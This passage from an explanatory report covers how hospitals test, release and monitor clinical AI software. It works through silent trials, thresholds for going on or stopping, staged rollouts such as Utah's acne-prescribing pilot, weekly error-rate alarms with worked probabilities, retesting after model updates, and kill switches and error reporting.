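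The last row matters as much, because the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is back, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Michigan's 60% therefore applies to only 70% of its sepsis cases, and the model gave an early alert for about 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%, of all of them. The same software would give early alerts for a smaller share of cases at a hospital with a slower laboratory.

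Less direct evidence suggests the same of record-trained generative models. RareSeek-R1's lead over general models shrank as the cases became less like its training records. Until developers publish results from hospitals that share no data platform with the training sites, a buyer should assume that a model will perform worse locally and measure how much worse.

### Running the software silently

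*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as prospective testing in the intended setting that doesn't affect care. The software reads current patients' records as it would in daily use, but the staff treating those patients can't see its output. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found no clear guidelines and wide variation in how researchers run these trials, so a hospital has to write its own trial plan.

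*The silent trial* describes a model that detected obstructed kidneys in infants from images. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in a silent run on live patients. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the infants' ages, which kidney was obstructed and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live patients.

For the triage warning about aortic dissection, a 90-day run could go like this:

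1. Write the plan. It names the exact version of the software, including its instructions and retrieval documents, the patient groups to compare, and the results that would lead the hospital to go on or stop. An ethics board approves it.
2. Connect the live feed. The software receives each note when the nurse saves it, and stores the text it received and the time it answered. Staff compare a daily sample with the real record, looking for lost units, truncated notes and text from the wrong patient.
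3. Hide the output. It goes to a database that neither the treating staff nor the reviewers can open.
4. Fix the reference diagnosis later. After 30 days, two emergency doctors who haven't seen the output decide whether each patient had a dissection on arrival, and a third settles disagreements. With 100 patients a day they can't read all 9,000 records, so they read those of everyone who had a chest scan, came back or died, plus a random few hundred of the rest.
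5. Compare the software with the staff. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring something close to the outcome that matters. Here that is the time between the hidden warning and the moment a nurse called a senior doctor. Among the sepsis cases that Epic's new model caught, Wong and colleagues found that its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first sign of suspicion, depending on the hospital.

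The hospital should then split the results by age, sex, ethnicity and language. Wong and colleagues did this for the first three and found no group in which Epic's model did much better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would predict. They did not report results by language, which matters more for software that reads prose. If 5% of the 9,000 patients needed an interpreter, those 450 people would be enough to measure a false-warning rate of 10% to within about 3 points. Differences in sensitivity have to be measured on stored cases, collected as described for emergency conditions, because 90 days would bring only about nine dissections.

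*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends stress-testing a model on inputs unlike anything in its training data before moving to the next stage. For a text model, these could include a note half in another language or one pasted into the wrong patient's file.

### Deciding in advance when to go on or stop

The plan needs to include the thresholds from the start, because almost any figure can look acceptable once managers have seen the results. The numbers below are illustrative.

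| Result over 90 days | Go on | Stop and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within ten minutes of arrival | At least 95% of patients | Under 90% |
| False warnings | At most 10 a day | Over 15 a day |
| False-warning rate in any patient group | Less than 3 points above average | More than 6 points above average |
| Dissections with no warning, out of about nine | None or one | Three or more |

A result between the two columns calls for a longer run. The last row is a weak test. Software that truly catches 90% of dissections would miss three or more of nine about 5% of the time, so the rule rarely stops good software. But it would stop only 54% of products that catch 70% of dissections. The rule is meant to detect severe failures, such as a feed that cuts off the second line of every note.

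### When the hidden output spots a danger

Suppose the software warns of a dissection in a man the nurse has sent to the waiting room. He could die if nobody tells the nurse. But showing the nurse every warning would end the silent run, and at the rates used earlier, only about one warning in 100 would be right.

A workable answer is to give one senior doctor who isn't treating the patients live access to the warnings. She reads the record behind each one and phones the department if, in her own judgement, the patient's condition is worrying. The log records her call, and the analysis keeps the software's original answer. Reviewing ten warnings a day at five minutes each takes less than an hour, but somebody has to be available day and night.

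The hospital could avoid the problem by storing the notes as they stood at triage and running the software on them a month later. Nobody would then see a warning while it could still help the patient. This seems acceptable because the software is still unproven and patients receive their usual care during the run. However, a delayed run doesn't test the live feed. Running the software live for two weeks with a doctor on call, then switching to delayed runs, seems a sensible compromise.

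*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how British radiologists tested software that prioritises chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer. They hid the output, reviewed it retrospectively and ruled out any intervention based on it. They then used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety case that the NHS requires. Such a plan should also specify what happens if the review finds a cancer that everybody missed, since contacting the patient is still worthwhile several weeks later.

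### Releasing it in stages

Even after the silent run, reader study and trial, the hospital shouldn't switch the software on everywhere at once. A Utah pilot shows one way to stage the release, although it concerns acne treatment rather than diagnosis. Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health has chosen topical acne treatments for adults from a preapproved list. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The middle stage covers 500 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it ends with the 500th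 patient, so it may cover only 400.

By the 3/n rule from the emergency tests, 100 prescriptions without a serious error in the first stage are compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. Software that makes a serious error once in 100 cases would still have a 37% chance of making none in the first stage.

A hospital can't simply copy the patient counts for each stage. The example emergency department sees 100 patients in one day and 500 in five, and there is a 60% chance that none of the 500 has a dissection. The department should instead move between stages after a set number of confirmed dissections. Reaching ten would take about 100 days.

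A rare-disease clinic that receives 20 referrals a week reaches 100 children in five weeks, but many of their diagnoses won't be confirmed for a year. At first, the clinic can count only the errors that show up at once, such as when the model reports findings that aren't in the child's file. It should wait for confirmed diagnoses before relaxing its review of the model's output much.

When the clinic loosens review of a diagnostic list, it can relax only the extra check by a second specialist, because the geneticist still reads every list and decides what to do. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, grade clinical software from A0 (information) to A4 (autonomous management). They argue that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 (advice alone) may remain the right level. There is little reason for the diagnostic list to go beyond A1.

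Review can become a formality when the reviewer is tired. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a law drafted by Utah officials that lists what doesn't count as meaningful review, including checking only a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, and review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. By that standard, the later stages of the acne pilot involve no meaningful review, and such a system could run in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement between clinicians and its software, but automation bias may have inflated that figure.

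A hospital could borrow terms for its own release plan from the contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The contract lasts 12 months, bars the company from providing any service outside the agreed proposal, and requires changes to be in writing and signed by all parties. A fixed end date is useful because someone must then justify continuing.

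A staged release also needs to allow a tool to stay at its current stage. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that another Utah pilot, Doctronic's prescription renewals, was still in its initial phase in November, with a clinician authorising every request. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending it.

### A weekly alarm, worked through

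Suppose reviewers read 100 randomly chosen outputs a week and count the serious errors, meaning those that score 5 or more on the harm scale described earlier. The hospital has accepted a rate of 2% and raises an alarm at five errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of exactly k errors is

C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k outputs from 100. At 2%, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors are 13.3%, 27.1%, 27.3%, 18.2% and 9.0%. They add up to 94.9%, so the alarm sounds falsely in about 5% of weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, it sounds in about 56% of weeks. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

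| Alarm rule | True rate 2% (false alarm) | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 errors in 100 | 14% | 35% | 74% |
| 5 errors in 100 | 5% | 18% | 56% |
| 6 errors in 100 | 2% | 8% | 38% |
| 14 errors in 400 (four weeks together) | 3% | 32% | 94% |

With the five-error rule, the hospital would have two or three false alarms a year and would take just under two weeks on average to notice a rise in the serious error rate to 5%. After such a rise, three weeks would still have an 8% chance of passing without an alarm. If the software produces 700 outputs a week, the rise means 35 serious errors a week instead of 14, so each week of delay adds 21.

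Pooling four weeks of data separates good software from bad much better, but takes longer. A hospital can use both rules, the weekly one for sudden failures and the pooled one for slow decline. Both are poor at detecting a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 3%, which would add seven serious errors a week and could go unnoticed for months.

After an alarm, the reviewers should check a second sample before anyone withdraws the software. They could read another 200 outputs within two days and treat the problem as real if they find at least eight serious errors. They would find that many 5% of the time if the true rate of serious errors were 2%, and 79% of the time if it were 5%. Both checks would then give a false alarm about once in eight years. If an error has already harmed a patient, the hospital shouldn't wait for the second sample.

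These figures hold only if the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch four out of five, a true error rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the weekly alarm sounds 37% of the time instead of 56%. The hospital should therefore plant a few serious errors among the 100 outputs they review, to measure their catch rate.

### What a random sample won't find

If 1 in 1,000 patients with suspicious pain has a dissection, a weekly sample of 100 will include one about every ten weeks. With software that misses one in ten dissections, reviewers would find a miss about once every two years. The software could therefore become much worse at detecting dissections, its only task, while the weekly count of misses stayed at zero.

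For rare emergencies, the hospital has to start from the diagnosis and look back at the first visit. Each week, a simple search finds every patient whose scan report, readmission or death certificate mentions a dissection, and a doctor checks whether the software warned about that patient on the first visit. A rare-disease clinic can do the same each time a laboratory confirms a diagnosis, by looking up where the disease ranked on the child's original list.

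Monitoring can reveal some failures before anyone makes an error. Ordinary software can chart the length of notes, the share missing vital signs, the number of warnings and the share of cases in which the model declined to answer. If warnings jump from 10 to 25 a day right after an update to the record system, the data feed has probably broken.

Using the software can also distort the evidence about how well it works. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by antibiotic and culture orders. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the prediction then counts as correct. They found no change in the sepsis rate after the new model went live, which is reassuring, but they acknowledge that this problem has no standard solution. An alert is less likely to influence a diagnosis based on a scan or a gene test.

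Hospitals have few documented examples to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found many papers saying that hospitals need clear ownership, feedback channels and a way to retire models, but limited direct evidence of how organisations do any of this in routine practice.

### When the underlying model changes

The largest change after release is usually a new underlying model. AMIE, Google's medical system, shows how much can depend on it. Its version for managing patients over several visits adds components to a general model, including a second agent that checks each case against guidelines. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that these additions greatly improved results with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the older model AMIE runs on, but made almost no difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The AMIE preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease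 Management* (2025), confirms that the system used Gemini 1.5 Flash and suggests why newer models need less help. On one public leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Flash invented content more than 5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.7%.

The same could happen to a hospital's retrieval system, instructions and automatic checks, which staff chose to suit one model. After replacing that model, the hospital should test the new one with and without each of them. Some components will be needed with any model, such as the one that connects it to the hospital's records, as The Decoder points out about MIRA.

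A model that follows guidelines more often on average doesn't necessarily make fewer dangerous errors. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested seven Gemini Flash and Flash Lite models on 3,200 clinical scenarios. The share of answers that followed the guideline rose from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Major deviations fell from 0.78% to 0.49%, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. Between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, guideline adherence improved by 2 points while major deviations stayed at 0.8%.

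A hospital that compares two versions of a model on 300 ordinary cases would expect about two major deviations from each, too few to show which is safer. Its permanent test set should include a high proportion of dangerous cases, such as aortic dissections that look like back strain and children who have a treatable disease but arrive with a misleading letter. Both versions answer the same cases, and a doctor reads every case where their answers differ.

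The four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues kept Epic's original sepsis model running silently after they switched to the new one, so the two could be compared directly on the same patients. It would be safer to run the new version silently before the switch, while the old one is still in use. Not updating has drawbacks too. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the original model, although its positive predictive value in the comparison was only 7% to 14%.

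The hospital can't do any of this unless it knows which version of the model it has. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 35 of 131 studies of eye-imaging software reported the version they tested. The purchase contract should require notice of any change, and the supplier should keep the old version available until the hospital has finished its tests.

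### Guidelines, copied text and other changes

When a guideline changes, the old advice remains in the model's parameters even after staff update the document store. If patients who would have been sent home under the old guideline should now be scanned, the hospital should write 20 cases where the two guidelines differ and check which one the software follows.

Software can also take in its own earlier suggestions as evidence. Suppose it suggests autoimmune hepatitis for the fourteen-year-old with jaundice, and a busy doctor pastes the suggestion into the notes. At the next visit, the software treats "possible autoimmune hepatitis" as a clinician's opinion and ranks the disease higher. If a developer later trains a model on those notes, the error spreads to other patients. For the disease that affects 50 people in 100,000, the software raises about 1,000 false alarms. If doctors copy one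 in ten of these into the notes, the records will contain 100 false mentions of the disease, twice the number of people who have it.

The hospital should mark machine-written text in the record with its source and date, and keep it out of both the software's input and any future training data. A doctor who agrees with a suggestion should write the reason in her own words. Marking has to start on the day the software is released, because nobody can reliably tell machine-written text from human-written text afterwards.

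How much retesting a change requires depends on what it could affect.

| Change | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|
| New underlying model | The full test set, a fresh calibration curve and a silent run; then back to the first release stage |
| New instructions or randomness setting | The full test set, with several runs per case |
| New guideline or documents | Cases on which old and new advice differ, plus some unrelated cases |
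| New laboratory units or note template | A check of the feed before the switch, then a week of closer review |
| New screen layout or wording | A small reader study, since the answers are the same but doctors may treat them differently |
| New ward or patient group | The whole assessment, from the intended-use statement onwards |

Small changes add up, so it makes sense to run the full test set every six months even if nobody reports a change.

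### Switching it off and reporting errors

In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026), health IT leaders say that hospitals increasingly plan how to shut off AI software before launching it. The senior doctor or nurse in charge of the shift should be able to switch off the triage warning at once, without asking a manager or the supplier. They need this authority because a delayed shutdown could lead to a patient's death, while an unnecessary one would require a few hours of extra vigilance from the department. Turning the software back on should require approval from a named safety lead who has reviewed the cause of the shutdown.

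Limiting what the software does is sometimes better than switching it off. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that support them no longer hold. If the laboratory feed stops, the software can withhold answers that depend on blood results. If the weekly alarm is confirmed, the hospital can go back to checking every output. The hospital should suspend the software after serious harm to a patient or an unexplained change of version. While the software is off, the screen has to show that it is. The department should practise working without it a few times a year.

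Staff need to be able to report an error within seconds, for example by pressing a button beside each output. The button saves the output, the input text, the software version and the time, and the clinician adds a line about what was wrong. A named person reads every report the same day, grades the harm and tells the reporter what happened next, since people stop reporting when they hear nothing back. Serious cases also go to the supplier and, where the law requires it, to the regulator.

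Hospitals cannot infer the error rate from the number of reports, because a week without reports may mean that the software did well, that staff were too busy to report its mistakes, or that they had stopped noticing them.

Utah's draft law would require hospitals to state in writing, for every AI tool, which version is running, how independently it acts and which patients it is for. They would also have to state who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about failures, and who responds to legal claims.
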